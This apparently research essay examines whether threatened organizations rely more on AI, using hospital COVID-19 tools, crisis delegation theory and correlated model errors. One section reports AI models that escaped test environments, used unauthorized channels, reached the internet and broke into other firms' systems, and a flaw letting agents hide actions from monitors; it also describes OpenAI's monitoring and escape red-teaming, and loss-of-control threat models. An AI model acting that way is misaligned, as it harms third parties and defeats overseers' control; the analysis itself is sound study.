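The predictions can also conflict. In a firm that has barely used AI, overload and the wish for control both make a new system attractive, but habit discourages adopting one. The 1981 model doesn't specify which would be stronger.

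### Why threat might reduce reliance

Leaders may want to make important decisions themselves, especially if they doubt that they control events. An AI system whose reasoning they can't follow may add to that doubt. Leaders may also drop the system because learning to use it takes time they no longer have.

Fear of blame could discourage a threatened institution from relying on an AI system, or encourage it to. A hospital director who harms patients by following an untested system has an obvious mistake to answer for. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* notes that organizations can suffer lasting consequences if people come to see them as incompetent or untrustworthy. But a director can also shift some of the blame onto the system. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which classifies the risks of using AI at work, warns that wider use makes it less clear who is responsible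 for errors.

*In scramble to respond to Covid-19, hospitals turned to models* (Reuter, 2021) reports that Stanford Medicine used a set of rules to decide which staff to vaccinate first during the pandemic. The rules favored administrators and doctors who saw patients remotely, and passed over most of the 1,300 residents, front-line doctors who are still in training. After an outcry, Stanford blamed a "complex algorithm", although the rules involved no machine learning. The case shows that an institution can use an algorithm as an excuse afterward, which leaders may notice when they next face an unpopular choice. It doesn't show that Stanford adopted the rules to avoid blame.

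Leaders are also likely to trust AI less when an AI system caused the crisis. If Calder's forecasting system ordered £6 million of parts that nobody needs, the managing director will probably not ask it how to recover. She might still consult a different system, though, or let the same one handle other tasks.

To test these predictions against one another, a researcher would have to find out, before the crisis, how often an organization used its AI system and for which decisions, and then ask its leaders who they expect to be blamed.

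### What a direct test would require

None of the threat experiments described earlier gave a group an AI adviser. The Navy students who expected tear gas yielded more often to their partner's answer, but they believed the partner was a person. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* warns that people who decide under pressure might accept an AI system's decisions without meaningful control over the results. This warning describes a possibility and concerns pressure in general, which a busy office can produce even when it is not under threat.

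*Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) lists factors that earlier studies identified as affecting whether organizations adopt AI, including cost, data quality, employees' trust, the organization's attitude to risk, and bureaucracy and centralized decision-making. Some of these overlap with threat-rigidity. If a threat centralizes decisions and makes managers more cautious, it might change whether they adopt AI. But the list doesn't show how these factors change when an organization is in danger. Adopting a new system, which can take a year, is also different from relying more on one that is already installed.

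Kamphuis's evacuation exercise could be adapted to test directly whether threat makes teams rely more on an AI system. Researchers would give every three-person team a system that reads all the messages. Half the teams would practice with it beforehand, and half the teams in each condition would be led to expect a loss of oxygen. The researchers would then count how often members ask the system for information and how often they ask each other. To distinguish consulting the system from following it, they would have it make some recommendations that contradict a teammate's information, and record how often the team accepts them. They could also give the leader a button that lets the system send instructions without review. If the hypothesis is right, threat will increase reliance most in the teams that practiced.

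### Hospitals and the Epic Deterioration Index

American hospitals faced a version of this choice in the spring of 2020, with a much simpler system than current AI models. The Epic Deterioration Index combines information from a patient's chart, such as age, vital signs and laboratory results, into a score from 0 to 100 that estimates the patient's risk of getting worse. Epic, a large vendor of electronic health records, had trained it on more than 130,000 patient encounters, all from before the pandemic, according to IEEE Spectrum's *AI Can Help Hospitals Triage COVID-19 Patients*.

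Many hospitals began using the index for COVID-19 patients before anyone had independently tested it on them. *'Err On The Side Of Patient Care'* (2020), an April summary by KFF Health News, puts their number in the dozens and reports that physicians felt they could not wait for validation, which can take months or years. Epic stated that more than 50 health systems already used the index and that 21 organizations were applying it to more than 16,000 COVID-19 patients.

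The hospitals did have some evidence. In March, Epic released an update that let them check the index on their own patients, and by the end of the month six organizations had results for about 3,000 patients. Epic told IEEE Spectrum that the index performed well and needed no changes. But a hospital that relied on that conclusion was trusting Epic to judge its own product, and Epic had an interest in a favorable result.

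Michigan Medicine, a 1,000-bed health system, expected at least three times as many patients as it could hold. It planned a field hospital in an indoor running track and needed to decide which patients were stable enough to go there. Two weeks before the planned opening, it chose Epic's index. Karandeep Singh, who chaired the committee responsible for such tools, told Reuter that in the short term "we had to go with the score we had".

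Michigan then tested the index. *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients* (2021) covers 392 hospitalizations for COVID-19 at a large academic medical center between March and May 2020. In 103, the patient died or needed a ventilator or intensive care. The area under the curve was 0.79, which means that if we picked at random one patient who got worse and one who didn't, the first would have the higher score 79 percent of the time.

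At the high-risk threshold the researchers examined, the index flagged 14 percent of patients, or about 55. About 40 of these got worse, typically about a day after their score first crossed the threshold. Another 63 patients got worse without ever reaching it, so a hospital that waited for a high score would have missed most of the patients who got worse. The researchers concluded that this low sensitivity limited the index's use as an early warning.

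The index worked reasonably well even though COVID-19 was new. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later combined tests covering almost 543,000 encounters, most of them unrelated to the early pandemic, and also found an area under the curve of 0.79. But results varied a great deal between hospitals, so the doctors who used the index early were taking a gamble. It turned out reasonably well, but they couldn't have known in March that it would.

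The hospitals' choice of tool fits the prediction about routines. *Stanford tests EHR tool*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Stanford chose Epic's index because it was already part of the hospital's records system. Convenience alone could explain this choice, since a calm administrator with time to prepare would also prefer software that was already running. Stanford also evaluated the index before using it on its patients, which suggests that not every hospital rushed to use familiar tools.

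Some hospitals used the emergency to develop unfamiliar tools, contrary to the hypothesis's prediction that threatened organizations fall back on familiar routines. Cleveland Clinic developed one model to predict who would test positive while tests were scarce, and another to decide which patients its overwhelmed nurses should call every day. Stanford later built its own model, spent several months testing it on earlier patients, and shelved it when cases fell.

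Others, including Duke Health, UC San Francisco Health and Dignity Health, told Reuter that they had not used machine learning in their response. An official at Duke explained that a model suited to last month's conditions might not suit next month's. LAC+USC Medical Center, a large public hospital in Los Angeles, avoided predictive models even during an alarming surge the following winter. Its chief medical information officer said that the hospital was concentrating on its core competencies. The hospital had no habit of using AI and, as the threat-rigidity hypothesis would predict, kept to what it knew when threatened.

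Nobody knows how common each response was. Reuter contacted 80 hospitals for a MedCity News survey, and 12 of the 26 that replied had used machine learning or automated decision systems in the pandemic. The share among all 80 could be anywhere from 15 percent, if none of the other 54 used them, to 83 percent, if all of them did. Larger hospitals and academic centers used them more often, which may reflect money and technical staff more than threat.

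Michigan's reliance on the index also remained limited. The index helped rapid response teams choose which patients to check on, so a high score led to more human attention. Singh's team found a threshold below which 90 percent of patients wouldn't need intensive care, but did not think this was good enough to decide who should go to the field hospital. They would have considered using it if patients had far exceeded capacity, which never happened. A worse emergency might therefore have led Michigan to follow the index rather than just consult it. Even then, the shortage of beds would have forced someone to choose between patients, whether or not fear had narrowed anyone's thinking.

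### A company threatened by its own agents

In July 2026, OpenAI faced a threat from its own AI models. OpenAI acknowledged in its account of the incident that, during tests of their hacking ability, several models communicated through unauthorized channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and accessed other organizations' systems. One of the targets was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

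OpenAI responded by restricting its agents. On 20 July it shut down the service in which they ran code during training, and later restored it with tighter limits. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, also described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well, on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

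In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The company resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

These pauses are evidence against any simple claim that a threatened institution will give AI more authority. People at OpenAI took away abilities that the agents had used every day, and the company said that doing so greatly hurt its research. The pauses fit the prediction that leaders distrust AI when it is the source of the threat. They also suggest that an institution can interrupt a routine it depends on, at least for a few weeks.

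But the company withdrew trust from particular models and activities and kept using others. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* states that the August measures did not pause all research, training or products. On 7 August, OpenAI placed extra restrictions on Astra, a new model that it thought might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, in the training work OpenAI analyzed, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, while the amount assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent. The increase offset about 85 percent of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by about 2 percent.

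OpenAI also relied on AI to make AI safer. In its new monitoring system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which look for signs such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system alerts several human teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

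For the most serious alerts, then, people follow the monitoring system by default, but the default is to stop, so a false alarm wastes some of OpenAI's time and computing power. A default that carried out an agent's plan unless somebody objected within 30 minutes would be much more dangerous, even though people would have the same chance to intervene. But the monitor protects OpenAI only if it raises the alarm. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in a review earlier that year, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

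During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found unknown flaws in software and errors in how OpenAI had set up its services, some of which let them reach the live internet. OpenAI said it fixed these before training resumed. It also told METR and Redwood that it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified this.

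OpenAI expects its models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. This looks like a return to a dominant response, since OpenAI is best at building and running AI. Another, more practical explanation is that agents produce far more activity than people can read, so even a calm security team might want software to examine it. Without a comparison, we can't tell from this case whether the threat made OpenAI rely on AI monitors more than the volume of work required.

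Hugging Face may have made a similar choice while under attack by rogue AI agents. According to a headline in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, the company defended itself with GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. If so, it used one developer's AI to defend against another's. The headline doesn't establish whether Hugging Face's staff consulted the model or let it act, or whether they had used it before.

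Neither company is typical. OpenAI knows more about AI than almost any hospital or ministry, earns its money from it, and had a public reason to show restraint. It could also pause training without shutting down its products. A hospital whose AI system schedules every operation could not so easily stop using it for two weeks. Although AI was part of OpenAI's daily routine, its leaders had kept the decisions that allowed them to stop it. The company reports that people still decide whether to scale up, pause or release its systems, and that high-level planning makes up very little of its agents' work.

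### Whether crises speed delegation

People who worry about losing control of AI sometimes argue that a crisis would speed up the transfer of decisions to machines. Leaders would have too little time to consult people, so they would hand powers to the faster AI, and nobody would later take them back. Threat-rigidity seems to explain why leaders would act this way. But two of the best-known accounts of a gradual loss of control give crises a different role.

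*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how a society could come to depend on AI before a crisis. Early on, systems that seek influence gain it by being useful, for example by giving sensible policy advice so that people consult them more often. Eventually society depends on so many automated systems that it could not recover if they failed together. Christiano thinks such a failure would probably come at a time of vulnerability, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Some systems would fail because the shock exposed them to conditions they had not met in training, and their failures would make other systems malfunction too.

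In Christiano's account, leaders delegate mostly in good times, and the danger of having done so becomes clear in the crisis. He doesn't claim that they delegate faster once the crisis begins. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar sequence for gradual loss of control, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe.

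Kulveit and colleagues don't list crises among the main reasons for delegation either. They expect companies to hand decisions to AI because competitors do, because AI labor is cheap to copy, and because rules for AI are looser than rules for employees. Governments would delegate to keep up with rival states, run their administration more efficiently and gain control. Organizations face all these pressures in ordinary times and could yield to them without any sense of crisis.

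The claim that crises speed delegation therefore goes beyond these theories and needs its own evidence. An organization would have to hand over more during a crisis than it otherwise would have, and keep some of the change afterward. Suppose Calder lets its AI system make 20 more kinds of decision during a bad winter, when it would have handed over 3 in an ordinary year. If Calder takes back 18 by the following year, the system keeps only 2 and has less authority than it would have had without the crisis. If Calder takes back only 5, the system keeps 15, as many as it would have gained in five ordinary years.

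The hospital cases offer some evidence that a crisis speeds adoption, since several hospitals used Epic's index before they would normally have considered it ready. They offer little evidence of lasting delegation, since Michigan never let the score decide where to send patients and Stanford shelved its own model when the emergency eased. At OpenAI, a crisis caused by AI had the opposite effect, slowing some of the company's work and leading it to restrict its agents. This also resembles Christiano's prediction that people may be unable to muster a response until they get a clear warning. He added that if we deal well with small failures, we may get no medium-sized warnings before a very large one.

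Even a short crisis could have lasting effects if people lose the ability to do the work themselves. Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms and workers who expect automation have less reason to invest in human skills, which makes automation more necessary. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* likewise associates long use of automation with a loss of skill. If Calder dismissed its purchasing staff during the bad winter, the managing director might want to take purchasing decisions back from the AI system in the spring and find nobody who knew the suppliers. The layoffs would then have made the delegation permanent, and Calder might have laid off the staff to save money even if nobody had been afraid.

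*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the gradual accounts on different grounds, for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. OpenAI's pauses were interruptions, but they were short, and in August most of the computing power moved to other models. Competition could limit longer pauses. Christiano expects that states that sharply slowed AI development would quickly fall behind economically and militarily, and Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind too.

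Whether a crisis speeds delegation to AI may therefore depend on where the danger comes from. A government that fears a rival's faster AI has a reason to hand its own AI decisions it would otherwise keep. If its own system has just attacked a hospital, it has a reason to take those decisions back. Both reasons could also apply at once, if a rival's system carried out the attack and only another AI seemed fast enough to stop it.

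## What is lost when one AI system replaces several sources of advice

Suppose Calder Boilers now relies on one AI system. The managing director used to ask her five department heads how many boilers builders would order next month, and each worked out an answer from their own contacts and figures. Now all five ask the system and pass on its number, so their forecasts agree more closely than before. But the heads' mistakes can no longer offset one another, and she can no longer use their disagreements to tell when a forecast is uncertain.

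### What five advisers are worth

Averaging several forecasts helps because people who err for different reasons sometimes err in opposite directions. Suppose n equally accurate advisers make errors with variance v, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ. The error of their average then has a variance of

v × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

If m advisers made completely independent errors, the variance would be v / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent sources:

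m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) treats a set of dependent sources as equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

Calder's department heads read the same trade press and deal with the same builders, so they make many of the same mistakes. If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.6, the five of them are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5 independent advisers. When one system gives all five the same answer, ρ is 1 and they count as one adviser. Calder has lost about half an independent adviser, not the four that a headcount would suggest. If ρ had been 0.2, it would have lost almost two.

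| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Worth of 5 sources | Worth of 30 sources | Most that any number can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 30 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The formula leaves out some of the loss. It covers errors that vary from case to case, so it ignores a bias that everyone shares. If every head's forecast is 50 boilers too high, the average is also 50 too high. The formula also treats each adviser only as a source of numbers. A service engineer who mentions that builders have started asking about heat pumps may change what the managing director decides to forecast, and averaging boiler forecasts would not have that effect.

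### When competitors share an algorithm

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry is that they will all fail together when conditions change. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse on average even in normal conditions, and even when it is more accurate than the people it replaces.

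In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest candidate still available on its ranking. If both use the algorithm's ranking, the second firm to choose always gets the algorithm's second choice. If each makes its own ranking, the second firm often gets its own first choice, because the other firm preferred someone else. Under the model's assumptions, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either ranking is better on average than the second choice on that ranking.

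Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does better by adopting the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, even though the two firms would hire better people overall if neither adopted it. The table gives an invented example with three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0 to whoever hires them. It uses the Mallows model, one of the models of imperfect ranking in their paper.

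| How both firms rank candidates | Chance that the top choice is the best candidate | Average combined value of the two hires |
|---|---|---|
| Each makes its own ranking | 57% | 2.48 |
| Both use a slightly better algorithm | 60% | 2.47 |
| Both use a much better algorithm | 64% | 2.54 |

The loss in the middle row is only about half a percent, and a further improvement in the algorithm more than makes up for it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a hiring market with shared advice and concludes that monoculture in such a market does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

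The result also depends on competition. Calder's departments would face the same problem if two of them hired from the same applicants. Usually, though, one department's choice doesn't limit another's options, so their main danger is making the same mistake at the same time.

Applicants can lose more than the firms do. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants the model ranked highest. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3 percent if each firm had chosen its interviewees at random. Good independent recruiters would presumably have rejected some of these applicants too, though, because they were unsuited to the job.

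### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

Asking one model several times adds very little. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) had 15 models answer questions about quantities that people can only estimate. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, so by the formula above, 30 answers were worth about 1.1 independent ones. For answers from different models, the correlation was 0.59, which makes 30 answers worth about 1.65 independent ones.

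Fortuna and Bertalanič also let copies of a model see one another's answers and revise their own. After three rounds, the spread of answers within a team had shrunk by 93 percent, but the copies' shared error had hardly changed. A manager who saw them agree would have had no more reason to trust the answer. However, these models were much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer, using a larger group of models. Among 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another set, they gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random.

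Two models may agree on wrong answers more often than random guessing would predict simply because some wrong answers are tempting to everyone. To account for this, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used other models' responses to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. On average, pairs among their 38 models still agreed on wrong answers more often than these estimates and the models' individual error rates would predict.

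The leading models also tend to fail on the same questions, though it's unclear how strong this tendency is. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested one model from each of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 41 questions whose answers were in a large folder of financial documents. The average correlation between two models' results was 0.43 under the original grading and 0.21 under a provisional regrading. Six equally accurate sources with those correlations would be equivalent to about 1.9 or 2.9 independent ones, respectively, though Sánchez did not calculate this.

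Forecasting is closer to what Calder's managing director needs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found that the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. This probably overstates how alike the models are, because even perfect forecasters would have correlated errors. If an event with a 30 percent chance happens, two perfect forecasters will both be off by 70 points. A community of human forecasters was much more accurate than any of the three models, but the models tested were older ones.

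As AI models improve, they may become more alike at some tasks and less alike at others. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more correlated errors, even after accounting for shared companies and architectures. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports a similar relationship among seven models in 64 simulated market scenarios. But *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs written by stronger models failed in more distinctive ways.

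### Buying from several vendors

Calder would probably recover little of its lost diversity by buying from several companies, because having the same developer seems to make models only slightly more likely to share errors. In one of Kim and colleagues' comparisons, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs of similar accuracy, and in another about 7 points more often. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.53 within a family of models and 0.46 between families on a mixed set of questions.

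Two products can also run on the same model under different names. If three of Calder's four advisory tools share a model, a majority vote repeats that model's answer. *Hidden Clones* (2026) analyzes a partial remedy, in which the models in each family first agree on one vote. This stops a large family from outvoting the rest, but it can't help if the families make the same mistake.

Different AI models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote could not show which one.

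Even a very large committee of AI models may have an error rate close to that of a single model. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected approve-or-reject votes from 28 models and estimated a correlation of about 0.6 between the judgments behind the votes of models from different families. In their simplest mathematical model, if each member is right 80 percent of the time, a correlation this high means that the majority vote of an infinitely large committee is wrong about 14 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a single member.

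Average correlations between sources' errors can hide how often every source is wrong at once. Suppose three advisers are each wrong on half of all questions, and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. Depending on how the errors overlap, all three could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions or on none. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, about 5 percent. A few of those problems may have had faulty answer keys, but no vote among the models could have produced the right answers to the rest.

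Combining AI models can still reduce errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which voting among three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. It also cites one in which combining models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the deviations of Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks had a correlation of 0.12, while eight other models averaged 0.90 with one another. A buyer could therefore find two models whose errors are nearly independent, but would have to measure those errors to identify them.

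### When one system is the better choice

Losing diversity matters less if the single system is more accurate. Suppose each of Calder's five department heads has a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of 100 boilers a month. If the correlation between their errors is 0.6, the average of their forecasts has a typical error of about 82, so a system with a typical error of 70 would do better. But if the correlation were 0.2, their average would have a typical error of 60, and the system would do worse.

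Calder could also keep both forecasts. If the system's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with those of the five heads' average, a simple average of the two forecasts has a typical error of about 66 boilers, compared with 70 for the system alone. The managing director would have to decide whether reducing the error by four boilers is worth five people's time, and in many months it wouldn't be.

One system can also reduce the poor coordination and delay described earlier, because it can give all of Calder's depots the same delivery plan within a minute. A small mistake in that plan may do less harm than five plans that send trucks to the same builder.

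Tests of AI models often favor the best single model as well. Chen found that combining models rarely beat it, and Fortuna and Bertalanič found no mixture that did. But these comparisons identify the best model from its results on the test questions, and a manager facing a new kind of crisis doesn't know in advance which model will handle it best. Combining models can also work when the better ones get more weight. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, estimated the reliability of nine small models from their patterns of agreement, without using correct answers. The weighted combination scored 2.0 percentage points higher than the best of the nine.

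A threat may also change how accurate the system is. Suppose that when the rules for new houses change, the system's typical error rises from 70 to 200, because it learned from orders placed under the old rules. The error of the heads' average rises only from 82 to 120, because they talk to builders. If the cost of an error grows with its square, Calder does better with the system as long as fewer than about 7 percent of months involve such a change. A firm that turns to the system because it is under threat may already be in such a month. But the system could also do better than the heads under threat, since a system that reads new regulations might detect the change before any of them do.

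### How emergency reliance could last

After the crisis, Calder might keep relying on the system even if it could replace the staff it had cut. Suppose five analysts who gather forecasts independently cost £200,000 a year and improve decisions by £230,000. That net benefit of £30,000 makes them worth keeping in a normal year, but during the crisis Calder can't pay them and lets them go. When orders recover, hiring and training replacements would cost £150,000, which would take five years to earn back. A managing director who plans to leave in three years would rather keep the system.

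Channels can disappear without any layoffs. If nobody answers the service engineers' reports for a year, the engineers will probably stop writing them, and new engineers won't learn that anyone wanted them. Forecasting skill may fade in the same way. Once nobody makes a separate forecast, Calder also has nothing to compare with the system's answers until the actual orders come in, so the company may not notice that the advice has got worse.

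The earlier cases give only indirect evidence about this. Managers could become less directive after the 2008 crisis without rehiring anyone, and Stanford could shelve its pandemic model, presumably because its doctors had never stopped assessing patients. One OpenAI team stopped holding office hours, which shows that a human source of advice can disappear, but there was no crisis and the team could presumably start holding them again.

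A direct test would compare organizations that adopted similar systems in an emergency, some of which cut the staff who had done the work and some of which kept them. Researchers would measure how well people did the task without the system before adoption and again a year or two after the crisis. If reliance on the system lasted only in organizations that had cut staff, lost capacity would be a better explanation than habit or lingering fear.

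### Safeguards

A manager can protect against shared errors by also hearing from people directly, without going through the AI system. At Calder, two service engineers could write to the managing director once a week, in their own words and without an AI summary. If their joint forecast were as accurate as the system's and the correlation between their errors and the system's were only 0.2, adding it would give her the equivalent of about 1.7 independent sources (2 / 1.2). That is about as many as 30 answers from the different models in Fortuna and Bertalanič's study.

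The channel works only if the engineers form their view before they see the system's answer. If they ask the same system what to write, she still has only one source. Spiro looked for this kind of influence in 179 forecasting questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved toward those of AI models, but this could be because forecasts were generally moving toward the correct answer. The study had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Its forecasters were also unusually skilled, and less confident employees may copy AI answers more.

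An overloaded managing director may also leave the engineers' letters unread. It would help to keep the letters short and to have a rule that any serious disagreement with the AI system delays the decision until she has reviewed the disagreement. Because delay has drawbacks, the rule suits major decisions, such as closing a factory, better than routine ones, such as ordering screws.

When an organization adds a second automated source, having different errors from the first matters more than being a different brand. Suppose Calder's system has a typical error of 70 and it can add one of two others. One has a typical error of 75 and a correlation of 0.9 with the first. Averaging the two gives an error of about 71, which is no better than the first system alone. The other has a typical error of 90 but a correlation of 0.2, and averaging it with the first reduces the error to about 62. *Don't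 Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) argues more generally that the most accurate models are the best choice when errors are independent, but a less accurate, more varied set can do better when errors are correlated.

The results of *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) also support this. Checkers from another model family did not share fewer errors with the original judge. Replacing the judge's verdicts with those of a second stage gained 10 percentage points where their errors were least alike and 3 points where they were most alike, though the comparison covered only six arrangements. Calder could test both candidates on fifty past decisions with known outcomes and count how often both are wrong. It would need to repeat the test after every update.

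Different data may matter more than a different model. Two systems that read only Calder's daily order count will both miss a change in building rules that has not yet affected orders, whereas a survey of builders might reveal it. Even with different data, if the managing director asks every source how large the discount should be, they might all fail to mention that builders no longer want gas boilers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes the same limit in software, where several models can catch mistakes in implementing a specification but not in the specification itself.

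Expiry dates deal with authority that lasts because nobody gets around to removing it. Calder could let the system place orders for 90 days, after which the power would lapse unless the board renewed it and recorded why. But boards can renew by habit, and an expiry date is useless if the purchasing staff have gone, because the board will have no choice but to renew. Calder would also have to commit to keeping enough staff to take the work back.

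Calder could test whether its staff can manage without the system by turning it off for purchasing one day a month. Staff would use their own records and supplier contacts, and the firm would compare their orders with those the system would have placed. This would keep their skills in use and reveal missing passwords or outdated price lists before an emergency. It would also give Calder independent forecasts, which it could use to calculate how often staff and the system make the same mistakes. If staff could handle only a tenth of the orders by hand, Calder would learn which orders to prioritize.

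All four safeguards take time or money and seem wasteful while the system works well, so a threatened firm that is cutting costs would be tempted to drop them first. Calder would need to set them up in a quiet year and give the board, or someone else other than the managing director, the power to keep them.
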